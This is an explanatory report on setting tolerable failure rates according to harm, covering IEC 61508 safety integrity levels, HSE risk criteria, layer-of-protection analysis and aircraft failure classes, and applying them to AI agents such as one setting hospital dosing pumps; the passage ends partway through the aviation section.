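# Failure-Rate Targets That Vary with Harm: Safety Integrity Levels, Aircraft Certification and AI Autonomy

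## Why a tolerable failure rate depends on the harm

Failures in chemical plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices can injure or kill people. No system works every time, so safety engineers set a maximum failure rate for each function, and they set it lower where a failure can do more harm. Two schemes have shaped this practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment that dates from the late 1990s, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of permitted failure rates. Aviation regulators classify failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and set a maximum probability for each class. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, have no settled scheme of this kind. Developers mostly judge them by the share of tasks they complete.

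Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 tasks a day in each of three jobs and gets 99% of them right, so it makes about ten mistakes a day in each job. In a sales office, it drafts emails. Staff read every draft before sending it, so they catch the mistakes and do some rewriting. In an online shop, it issues refunds. Some customers receive the wrong sum, the shop recovers part of the money, and the manager will want to know how often human clerks make the same mistake. In a hospital, it changes the settings on dosing pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. A mistake there gives a patient a drug at the wrong rate, which can kill the patient with some drugs.

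Rough prices make the gap visible. Say that each organisation can bear an average loss of 50 cents per task. The highest failure rate it can bear is then 50 cents divided by the cost of one failure. The costs here are invented for the illustration:

| Job | Cost of one failure | Highest bearable failure rate | The agent's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | $2 | 25% | well inside the limit |
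| Issuing refunds | $50 | 1% | at the limit |
| Setting a dosing pump | $5 million | 0.00001% | 100,000 times too high |

The pump's row assumes, far too pessimistically, that every wrong setting kills. But even if only one wrong setting in a thousand were fatal, the agent's failure rate would still be a hundred times too high. Safety engineers usually set a permitted frequency for a given grade of harm instead of pricing the harm, but the division works the same way.

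### Harm, risk and what counts as tolerable

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of an international technical report, collects the definitions that matter for AI. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A wrong refund is a borderline case, since nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks, but the same reasoning applies to money. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is a pump full of a strong drug with a line into a patient. Severity is how bad the harm is if a given failure occurs, and engineers usually grade it in classes. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is.

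"Combination" is vague, and Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, shows why that matters. Someone who cycles regularly is certain to suffer a scratch sooner or later, and has a small chance of dying under a car. The probability of harm is therefore 1. Combine that with the severity of a scratch and cycling looks about as risky as using a screwdriver; combine it with the severity of death and it looks like jumping off a tall building. Neither is right. The way out is an older idea of risk, in which each possible harm keeps its own probability:

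risk = (probability of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

With a dosing pump, as with the bicycle, the harm varies. Many wrong settings cause none, some cause a sore arm, and a few perhaps cause a death. A failure rate of 1% counts all of these equally, whatever their severity. Adding up the harms, weighted by probability, has a different weakness, because many trivial harms can outweigh a rare terrible one. This is a reason to set limits for one kind of accident at a time, as IEC 61508 does. Ladkin points to an annex that ties risk to the probability and consequence of a specified hazardous event.

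Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, and the standard defines safety as freedom from risk above that level. The first edition tied acceptance to "the current values of society", while the 2024 technical report refers instead to the current state of the art. Ladkin objects to the older wording. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, a risk of about 1 in 15,000 per person per year, and people went on driving. If that counts as acceptance, German roads were safe by definition, as were the roads in every other country. The objection seems right. Engineers can still derive failure targets once somebody has named a tolerable level, but they cannot calculate the level itself. A hospital or a regulator that wanted a limit for the pump-setting agent would have to choose one and defend it.

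### Random and systematic failures

The meaning of a failure rate depends on what causes the failures. The *Random Failure* entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reprints definitions from the international report ISO/TR 12489. A random failure comes from something like wear in a part or a lapse by a tired operator. Its timing can't be predicted, but its rate may be predictable from experience, which makes probability calculations possible. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. It happens whenever the triggering conditions recur, and repair without a design change usually won't remove it. The standard example is a software bug, which lies dormant in the code until some input triggers it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the focus of the discipline shifted from random hardware failures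 towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions from hardware.

A pump whose motor wears out has a random failure. An agent that misreads micrograms as milligrams whenever a doctor writes the unit in one particular way has a built-in weakness, and its failure rate depends on how many orders use that notation. If 1% of a hospital's orders do, a test on the hospital's orders will show a 1% failure rate, which will look just like a rate of wear. On a ward where every doctor writes the unit that way, the agent will fail every time. Agents built on language models can also succeed and fail at the same task on different runs, so chance affects whether a built-in weakness causes a failure, but the failure rate still depends on the mix of tasks.

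### Per task, per hour, per year

Engineers state failure rates in different units, and comparisons go wrong when people mix them. A rate per task, or per demand, is a probability: out of all the times someone calls on the system, how often does it fail? A rate per hour or per year is a frequency. The workload links them:

failures per hour = probability of failure per task × tasks per hour

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks an hour fails once an hour. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the yearly figure. The same one-in-a-thousand agent looks quite different at different workloads, assuming it runs around the clock:

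| Workload | Failures per hour | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task a day | 0.00004 | 0.4 |
| 10 tasks an hour | 0.01 | 88 |
| 1,000 tasks an hour | 1 | 8,760 |

The same rule applies to protective equipment in industry, such as a safety function, which brings a plant to a safe state against one specific hazard. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a function that opens a valve when the pressure in a gas drum climbs too high. The rate of dangerous events that its failure lets through equals the demand rate (how often the pressure climbs too high) times the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. In the example, the tolerable rate is one failure of the function per hundred years, which requires a PFD of 1 in 200 with two demands a year and 1 in 2,000 with twenty. Similarly, if an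 operator puts ten times as much work through a system without changing its per-task reliability, the accident rate rises tenfold.

IEC 61508 therefore gives each SIL one range of failures per demand, for functions that rarely have to act, and another of failures per hour, for functions that act often or all the time. The hourly measure, PFH, used to stand for "probability of failure per hour". ISO/TR 12489 treats that reading as obsolete because the quantity is an average frequency, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, an agent that does 10,000 tasks an hour and fails at one in 1,000 fails ten times an hour.

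Aviation states its limits per flight hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the strictest as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An agent with a 99% success rate that does ten tasks an hour fails once every ten hours, a hundred million times as often. Both rates are per hour, but comparing them overstates the agent's danger, because hardly any of its failures would be catastrophic.

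### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

Safety targets count only dangerous failures. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines both PFD and PFH in terms of dangerous failures, which leave a safety function unable to do its job. Ladkin contrasts a car engine that cuts out on starting, which is a nuisance, with a wheel that comes off at speed, which is a dangerous failure. A car maker could therefore halve the breakdown rate without making the car safer.

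Whether a failure is dangerous depends on what the equipment is for. In an example reprinted in the IADC Lexicon, a valve that will not close is dangerous if a safety system relies on closing it, and otherwise does not matter. The direction of an error can matter too. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a blog post by an Analog Devices engineer, describes a toxic gas sensor with a small error. The alarm may come too late if the sensor reads low, but a high reading only sets it off early, which is a nuisance, and IEC 61508 classes that failure as safe. With a dosing pump, whether underdosing is safe depends on the drug. Too little of a sedative may be harmless, even though too much can stop the patient breathing, whereas too little of an antibiotic can be fatal.

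Hospital data show how far the two counts can diverge. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, had trained observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, check 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts against the doctor's order and the local rules. These were infusions that human staff had set up, with no AI involved. The observers found:

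- at least one discrepancy, such as unlabelled tubing or a slightly late start, in 53% of infusions;
- at least one error, meaning a deviation serious enough to count in its own right, in 11.5%;
- a potentially harmful error in 1.1%, or 23 infusions;
- no error that they judged likely to prolong a hospital stay or do lasting harm.

One of the 23 cases was an antibiotic mixed at double strength and infused too fast, which left the patient with pain and red lumps along the arm. The failure rate of a hospital infusion can be anywhere from 53% to zero, depending on what counts as a failure. Nobody can infer the rate of serious failures from the rate of trivial ones. Error rates ranged from 2.7% to 24.4% across trusts and discrepancy rates from 13.5% to 100%, and Lyons and colleagues found no relationship between the two.

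In these figures, about one in ten of the infusions with errors had a potentially harmful one. If the same share of the pump-setting agent's mistakes were potentially harmful, its 1% failure rate would include a dangerous failure rate of 0.1%, or one potentially harmful setting a day at 1,000 settings a day. A survey study of nurses, *Medication administration errors in the domain of infusion therapy in intensive care*, cites a lower share, with about 2% of medication errors causing significant harm, which would mean one such case every five days. Neither rate would be acceptable in a hospital. Both estimates also rely on the share of harmful errors among human staff, and an agent may make different errors, such as entering a dose that any nurse would see was absurd.

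This distinction matters when setting a pass mark. An agent that stops and calls a nurse when an order is unclear has failed its task, on most ways of scoring, but has usually failed safely (unless the patient needed the drug at once). Although its success rate is lower, an agent that completes 95% of settings and hands back the other 5% is plainly a better choice for the ward than one that completes 99% and gets the remaining 1% wrong. Rabanser and colleagues make a related point about tests of AI agents, which is that an average success rate does not distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes one in the other 1%.

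### Autonomy levels

How much damage a failed task does depends partly on whether a person stands between the agent and the result. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
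| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and press an off switch |

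They treat the autonomy level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very able agent can still be required to ask before every step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 deployed agents and placed chat assistants mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents, which click through websites for the user, at L4 to L5.

An agent's level of autonomy does not indicate how much harm its actions could do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that run on the company's models. Anthropic's model Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk; retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. The ratings are a model's estimates of single actions out of context, so the decimals mean little, but it is plausible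 that autonomy and harm vary separately.

Feng and his co-authors consider stakes when advising which level to choose, recommending L1 for high-stakes expert work and L4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. But their proposed test of an agent's level does not vary the required success threshold, T, with the harm a failure would cause. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all of them, it counts as L5. If not, a user gives gradually more help, starting with the approvals typical of L4, until the agent reaches T, and the help it needed determines the level. Two agents that reached the same T unaided, one on meeting reminders and the other on dosing pumps, would both be rated L5.

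That is defensible if the level only describes how an agent behaves. It becomes a problem when the level is treated as permission, and Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue certificates that cap the autonomy at which an agent may run in a given environment. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this by recommending that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because every error takes effect when there is no human reviewer. But the reminder agent and the pump agent both lack a reviewer and differ only in the harm they can cause. Should the success rate required at a given level of autonomy therefore depend on the harm that a failed task can cause?

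## From a tolerable accident rate to a safety integrity level

Process engineers already make the permitted failure rate depend on the harm. They start with a possible accident and decide how often they could tolerate it. Then they estimate how often it would happen without protection, and the gap between the two figures becomes the target for a safety function. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a label for the size of that gap. Part 5 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers this reasoning and several methods of calculation. None of the methods is compulsory, and the standard has no list of functions with their SILs, so each plant has to work out its own.

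### From the accident to the target

Suppose the pressure in a gas drum at a chemical plant sometimes climbs too high. The engineers first need to name a specific hazardous event. "Trouble with the drum" could mean a slightly leaking seal or an explosion, which differ in both frequency and harm. "The drum bursts and kills someone on the walkway beside it" is specific enough for the engineers to set a tolerable rate for it.

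Next they set a tolerable frequency for that event according to its severity. Suppose the company settles on one fatal burst per drum in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. No drum will last that long, but a company with 1,000 of them would expect one fatal burst a century. For a burst that only injured someone, the company might accept 10⁻³ a year, a hundred times as often.

The third step is to estimate how often the event would happen without protection. IEC counts the ordinary control system and its operators as part of the unprotected plant, but leaves out everything installed for safety. A plant could understate its hazards by assuming that its ordinary controls almost never fail, so the standard limits how much reliability anyone may claim for them. Suppose the estimate for the drum is 0.2 bursts a year, or one every five years, and someone is always on the walkway.

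The rest is a division:

allowed probability that all protection fails = tolerable frequency ÷ unprotected frequency = 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The protection as a whole may fail at most once in 20,000 demands. It must therefore reduce the accident rate by a factor of 20,000, which IEC calls the necessary risk reduction.

An electronic shutdown can share the required risk reduction with other measures, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or an alarm that sends an operator to the drum. Better still, the designers can remove the hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), a reprint of the process industry's version of IEC 61508, puts inherently safe design first and protective systems second. A drum strong enough for the highest pressure that the pumps can produce will not burst from overpressure, even if the electronics fail. Some measures reduce the harm instead of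 the frequency. A blast wall might turn a fatal burst into one that only injures, and the company's tolerable rate for injury accidents is a hundred times its rate for fatal ones. The safety function's target is the reduction still needed after these measures.

### What a SIL measures

People easily mistake the SIL for a grade of severity, with SIL 4 for the worst accidents and SIL 1 for the mild ones. Severity does enter the calculation, through the tolerable frequency, but the unprotected frequency matters just as much. Here are two invented hazards on the same site, with the company's two tolerable frequencies from above and no other protection:

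| Hazardous event | Tolerable frequency | Unprotected frequency | Target PFD | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank collapses and kills one person | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years | 0.05 | 1 |
| A hose comes loose and injures one person | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 5 years | 0.005 | 2 |

The function that prevents an injury needs a higher SIL than the one that prevents a death, because hoses come loose much more often than tanks collapse. If the tank would collapse only once in 200,000 years without protection, it would need no safety function, even though a collapse would still be fatal.

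The SIL also applies to a function, not to a plant or a hazard. One safety system, with its sensors, computer and valves, often carries out several functions. According to Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, the whole system has to meet the highest SIL among its functions unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. A cheap SIL 1 function can therefore become expensive if it shares a computer with a SIL 3 function.

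For the hospital agent that sets dosing pumps, the seriousness of an overdose would likewise determine only how often overdoses can be tolerated. The reliability required of the agent would then depend on how many settings it makes and what other checks the ward has.

### The two target tables

For a function that acts no more than once a year, which IEC calls low demand mode, the measure is the average PFD:

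| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For a function that acts more often than once a year (high demand) or all the time (continuous mode), the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
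|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The measures differ because the failures cause harm in different ways. The drum's shutdown is almost always idle. If its valve sticks in March and the pressure next climbs in November, a test in June can find the fault before the shutdown is needed. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that the valve is stuck when the pressure climbs.

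An interlock that stops a metal press whenever a worker opens the guard is different, because the worker may open the guard fifty times a day. If the interlock breaks, the worker will open the guard again within minutes, long before any test, and may lose a hand. The accident would also expose the fault. The accident rate is therefore close to the rate at which the interlock breaks, and multiplying a PFD by fifty demands a day would be meaningless. In continuous mode, the failure itself starts the accident immediately, as when an aircraft's electronic flight controls fail dangerously.

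The two tables agree at about one demand a year, which is where IEC draws the line between the modes. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours. A function with a PFD of 10⁻³ and one demand a year lets through 10⁻³ dangerous events a year, or about 10⁻⁷ an hour, and both figures mark the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A check that caught the pump-setting agent's wrong doses would be far over the line, at ten wrong settings a day. (Medical electrical equipment has its own family of standards, so the pump is only an analogy here.)

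Both tables stop at SIL 4. Nobody may claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system, even if the calculated rate is lower. IEC bases these limits on its judgement of what designers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, and says that simple systems might do better. The limits still apply when parts are duplicated, because a "single system" can contain several parallel channels. Extra channels help greatly against wear, but a software error present in every channel will make them all fail at once.

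The floor matters for the worst accidents. If a burst in the drum could kill ten people and the company tolerated that only once in a million years, the division would give 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the floor for any single system. The engineers would have to add a separate kind of protection or change the design.

### Where the tolerable frequency comes from

Somebody has to choose the tolerable frequency used in the calculation, as Ladkin's objection about German roads suggests. The IEC says the choice should take into account the law, the regulator's guidelines, agreements between the people affected, industry standards and independent scientific advice. The most widely used numbers come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain.

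The numbers originated in work on nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect that person to keep reducing it. A risk is acceptable when they are content to leave it pretty much as it is. HSE also held that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgement, with experts advising them.

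HSE compared yearly risks of death to give readers a sense of scale. Solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend carried a risk of about 1 in 100, and the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining carried a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 person in a million a year, and lightning killed 1 in 10 million.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, applies the same scheme to industry in general:

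| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except for unusual groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In July 2024 HSE still described this as the approach its inspectors use. It calls the figures guidelines, to be applied with common sense, and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate in Britain was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Mining could have been more than ten times as deadly and still been within the limit for workers of 1 in 1,000 a year. The consultancy Risktec traces that limit to groups such as miners, quarry workers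 and deep-sea fishermen, and considers it lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical plants.

Most of the pressure comes from the duty attached to the middle band. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, summarises the duty as two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? The operator can reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

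The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money, and mentions a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit may be reasonable where the risk is high. Suppose a second valve would cut the frequency of a fatal burst from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ a year for 20 years. That would prevent an average of 0.0018 deaths, a benefit worth about £3,000. The company should fit the valve if it costs less than £3,000, and perhaps even at £30,000 if the drum's neighbours already live close to the limit. Reaching a tolerable frequency therefore does not end the duty, and a cheap improvement beyond the SIL target may still be compulsory.

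Social concern sometimes outweighs both individual risk and cost-benefit analysis, and HSE itself gives the licensing of activity providers as an example. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a consultation paper noted that such activities had a low historic risk of death and that formal licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear sites. The government licensed activity providers anyway, because people expected a very high standard of care for children.

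### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people an accident could kill. A worker with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying in an explosion has the same individual risk whether the explosion would kill one worker or a hundred. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged only just tolerable after improvements. That was a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns against applying it to different dangers such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

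The withdrawn guidance extended the point to other death tolls with a simple rule, under which ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency for the site |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 years |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years |

On a graph of frequency against deaths, with both scales logarithmic, this is a straight line with a slope of −1. With that slope, one accident with 100 deaths counts about as much as 100 accidents with one death each. A steeper line would treat the single large accident as worse. IEC leaves the slope to the organisation and notes that the public may be especially averse to large accidents. HSE, by contrast, preferred in its guidance to judge sites by their expected number of deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents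 extra mathematical weight. Anyone setting a harm-weighted threshold has to choose how much weight to give large accidents, because failure-rate calculations can't determine it.

The guidance calls risks above the line "uncomfortably high", but says that HSE did not force companies to reduce risks that were too high on societal grounds alone. HSE wanted companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones when old plant was due for replacement.

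### How companies misuse the figures

The limits cover everything that might kill a person, or every accident on a site, but a SIL calculation covers one event at one piece of equipment, so engineers have to divide the limit. They often make mistakes in doing so, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), safety consultants who review such calculations, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The paper gives examples from their practice but doesn't show how common the errors are, though it does cite HSE's finding that companies generally justify their targets poorly.

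In one of their examples, an engineer reasons that if the tolerable risk to one person is 10⁻⁵ a year, the tolerable risk to each of ten people must be 10⁻⁶. This is wrong, because a person's risk does not become less tolerable when nine colleagues share the danger. The number of people exposed matters only when calculating societal risk.

A subtler mistake is to estimate one kind of risk and compare it with the limit for the other. Suppose five workers take equal turns on the walkway by the drum, so that someone is always there. The risk that the drum kills a particular worker is then a fifth of the risk that it kills anyone. An engineer who compares the group's risk with the individual's limit will buy more protection than necessary, and one who compares the individual's risk with the group's limit will buy too little. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* gives the general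 rule that the estimate and the criterion must be of the same type.

Even a correct calculation of individual risk can give a surprising result, because the group with fewer deaths may face the higher risk. Stanley and colleagues imagine an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. The site employs 30 operators in shifts and only eight technicians, so each operator has a 1 in 5 chance of being among the dead and each technician a 1 in 2 chance.

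They report that similar plants with similar hazards use targets that are sometimes orders of magnitude apart, with no clear reason. In some cases the errors had led to a SIL 3 requirement for an event of low severity. In others several errors had cancelled out, and the corrected answer was about the same. As a remedy they propose targets for a single event. For existing plants they start in the middle of HSE's tolerable region, and for new ones at the stricter, broadly acceptable edge. Then they divide by ten, on the rough assumption that a site has about ten hazards of similar size:

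| Harm from one event | Existing plant, per year | New plant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 death | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 deaths | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

The factor of ten is a convention that they admit will not fit many sites. They defend it as good enough because the rest of the calculation is rough and engineers make it cautiously. That seems fair for a single plant, though it makes the second significant digit of any SIL calculation worthless.

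### A layer-of-protection calculation

The usual method in the process industry is layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. Engineers list the layers of protection between the first fault and the harm, and multiply their failure probabilities. Rausand's examples of layers include alarms with a defined operator response, pressure relief devices, automatic shutdowns, fire walls and evacuation procedures.

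Imagine two identical gas drums. One stands beside the walkway, where a burst would kill someone. The other is behind a wall, where a burst would injure someone. Each would burst 0.2 times a year without protection. An alarm tells an operator to relieve the pressure by hand, and the operator fails one time in ten. A burst would therefore still happen 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year, once in 50 years. An automatic shutdown has to deal with the rest:

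| | Drum by the walkway | Drum behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | One injury |
| Tolerable frequency, per year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Frequency after the alarm, per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PFD allowed for the shutdown | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 |
| SIL | 3 | 1 |

The drums, alarm and operator are the same, so the shutdown must be a hundred times more reliable only because the harm is greater.

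Without the alarm, the shutdown would need a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the fatal case, which is SIL 4. But the multiplication is valid only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. If both read the same pressure sensor, its failure disables both.

The required SIL depends as much on the company's targets as on its equipment, and the plant's age alone can change it by one level. Under Stanley and colleagues' figures for an existing plant, the fatal burst would be allowed to happen ten times as often, and the first shutdown would need only SIL 2. Under their figures for a new plant, the injury target would be ten times stricter, and the second shutdown would need SIL 2 instead of SIL 1.

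### Checking a single channel

Having set a target, the engineers have to see whether a design meets it. The simplest design has one channel: one sensor, one computer and one valve in a row, where the failure of any part disables the function. For such a channel, a standard approximation is

PFD = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate here covers only dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the function, which engineers call a proof test. Right after a proof test, the channel is known to work. The chance that it has failed undetected then grows steadily, reaching about the failure rate times the test interval just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that, which is where the 2 comes from.

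Say that the channel has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and that the plant tests it once a year:

PFD = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044

That is easily good enough for the drum behind the wall, where the limit is 0.05, but it is almost nine times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the drum by the walkway. The plant could meet that limit by testing the channel every 1,000 hours (about every six weeks), buying parts that fail a ninth as often, or adding a second channel.

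With yearly tests, the probability of failure rises to 0.0088 just before each test, twice the average. IEC suggests that organisations testing at long intervals might limit this peak, or require the function to stay within its SIL range for a set share of the time, for example 90%.

A channel can also be within SIL 3 and still miss the target, because SIL 3 covers a range of PFDs. A PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁴ falls within SIL 3 but is 80% above the walkway drum's target of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If an engineer records only "SIL 3" and not the target PFD, the drum can have too many fatal bursts even though the documents are all in order.

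The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and low, that every test is perfect and that every repair is immediate. It also counts only random failures, such as those caused by wear, and leaves out mistakes in the shutdown system's software. This is why each SIL sets requirements for how engineers develop the system as well as a target failure rate.

### Risk graphs

Many companies lack good figures for how often things go wrong, or do not want to do a calculation for each of several hundred functions. They can instead use a risk graph, a decision tree with a few questions that they answer in words. The questions usually cover how bad the harm would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could get away in time, and how often the event would happen without the safety function. Each answer selects a branch, and the last branch ends in a SIL, or in a note that the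 case needs no special safety function or needs more than one.

Each branch of the risk graph implies an accident rate, even though its conditions are written in words. If "people are rarely present" leads to SIL 2 and "people are often present" leads to SIL 3, the designer has assumed that people in the first case are exposed about a tenth as much. A designer who assigns SIL 2 to a fatal accident has also accepted some frequency of deaths, even if nobody calculated it. Companies with different tolerable frequencies therefore can't share a graph without calibrating it, which means giving every phrase a numerical range and checking that each path leads to a tolerable result. The IEC says its own sample graph illustrates general principles only, and includes an example calibration.

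Calibration tends to make the graph strict. IEC explains that, to be safe, the designers choose the SIL that would protect a plant at the worst end of every range, although hardly any plant is at the worst end of all of them. For example, "people are often present" might cover 10% to 100% of the time, and "the event is occasional" might cover 0.01 to 0.1 times a year. If the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, a plant at the top of both ranges needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴. A plant where people are present 12% of the time and the event happens 0.012 times a year needs a PFD of only about 0.007. Both plants fit the same descriptions, so the graph gives them the same target, which is about 70 times stricter than the second plant needs.

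For a low-risk function, relying on the risk graph may cost less than a proper analysis. It makes sense to sort functions quickly with the graph and do a full calculation wherever it gives SIL 3 or higher. The caution built into the graph's ranges offers protection only if the graph has been calibrated, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its result is 70 times too strict or 70 times too lax.

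### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force, but a third is almost finished. IEC closed the vote on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, on 13 November 2026 and still listed the part as in development afterwards (IEC, 2026). It closed the vote on Part 2, which covers the requirements for safety systems, on the same day. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

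The derivation should change little. For Part 5, which contains the methods for determining SILs, IEC (2026) announces only updated references and alignment with the other parts. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 that national committees voted on that year, keeps separate target tables for the two modes. It distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the quality of development a system has achieved, and it adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to the scope.

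## Failure probability classes in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators set a permitted probability for each grade of harm, so an aircraft maker has much less freedom than a chemical company, which chooses its own tolerable accident rates and works out a target for each safety function. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its binding rule for large aeroplanes mostly states the limits in words, such as "extremely improbable". The numbers are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular. Manufacturers may follow it or use another method that the agency accepts.

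### The five classes

The limits apply to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in or near it caused by one or more failures. A broken hydraulic pump is a failure, and it may take several such failures to cause a failure condition like the loss of all control over the aircraft.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Highest probability per flight hour |
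|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Too distressed or overworked to be reliable | 10⁻⁷ |
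| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ |

From minor upwards, each step divides the permitted probability by 100.

A failure condition can be classed as major even if it hurts nobody, because it leaves the crew busier and the aircraft less able to cope with another problem. A hospital using this scale might class an AI agent's mistake in setting a pump as major because it occupied the only nurse on the ward, even though the patient was unharmed.

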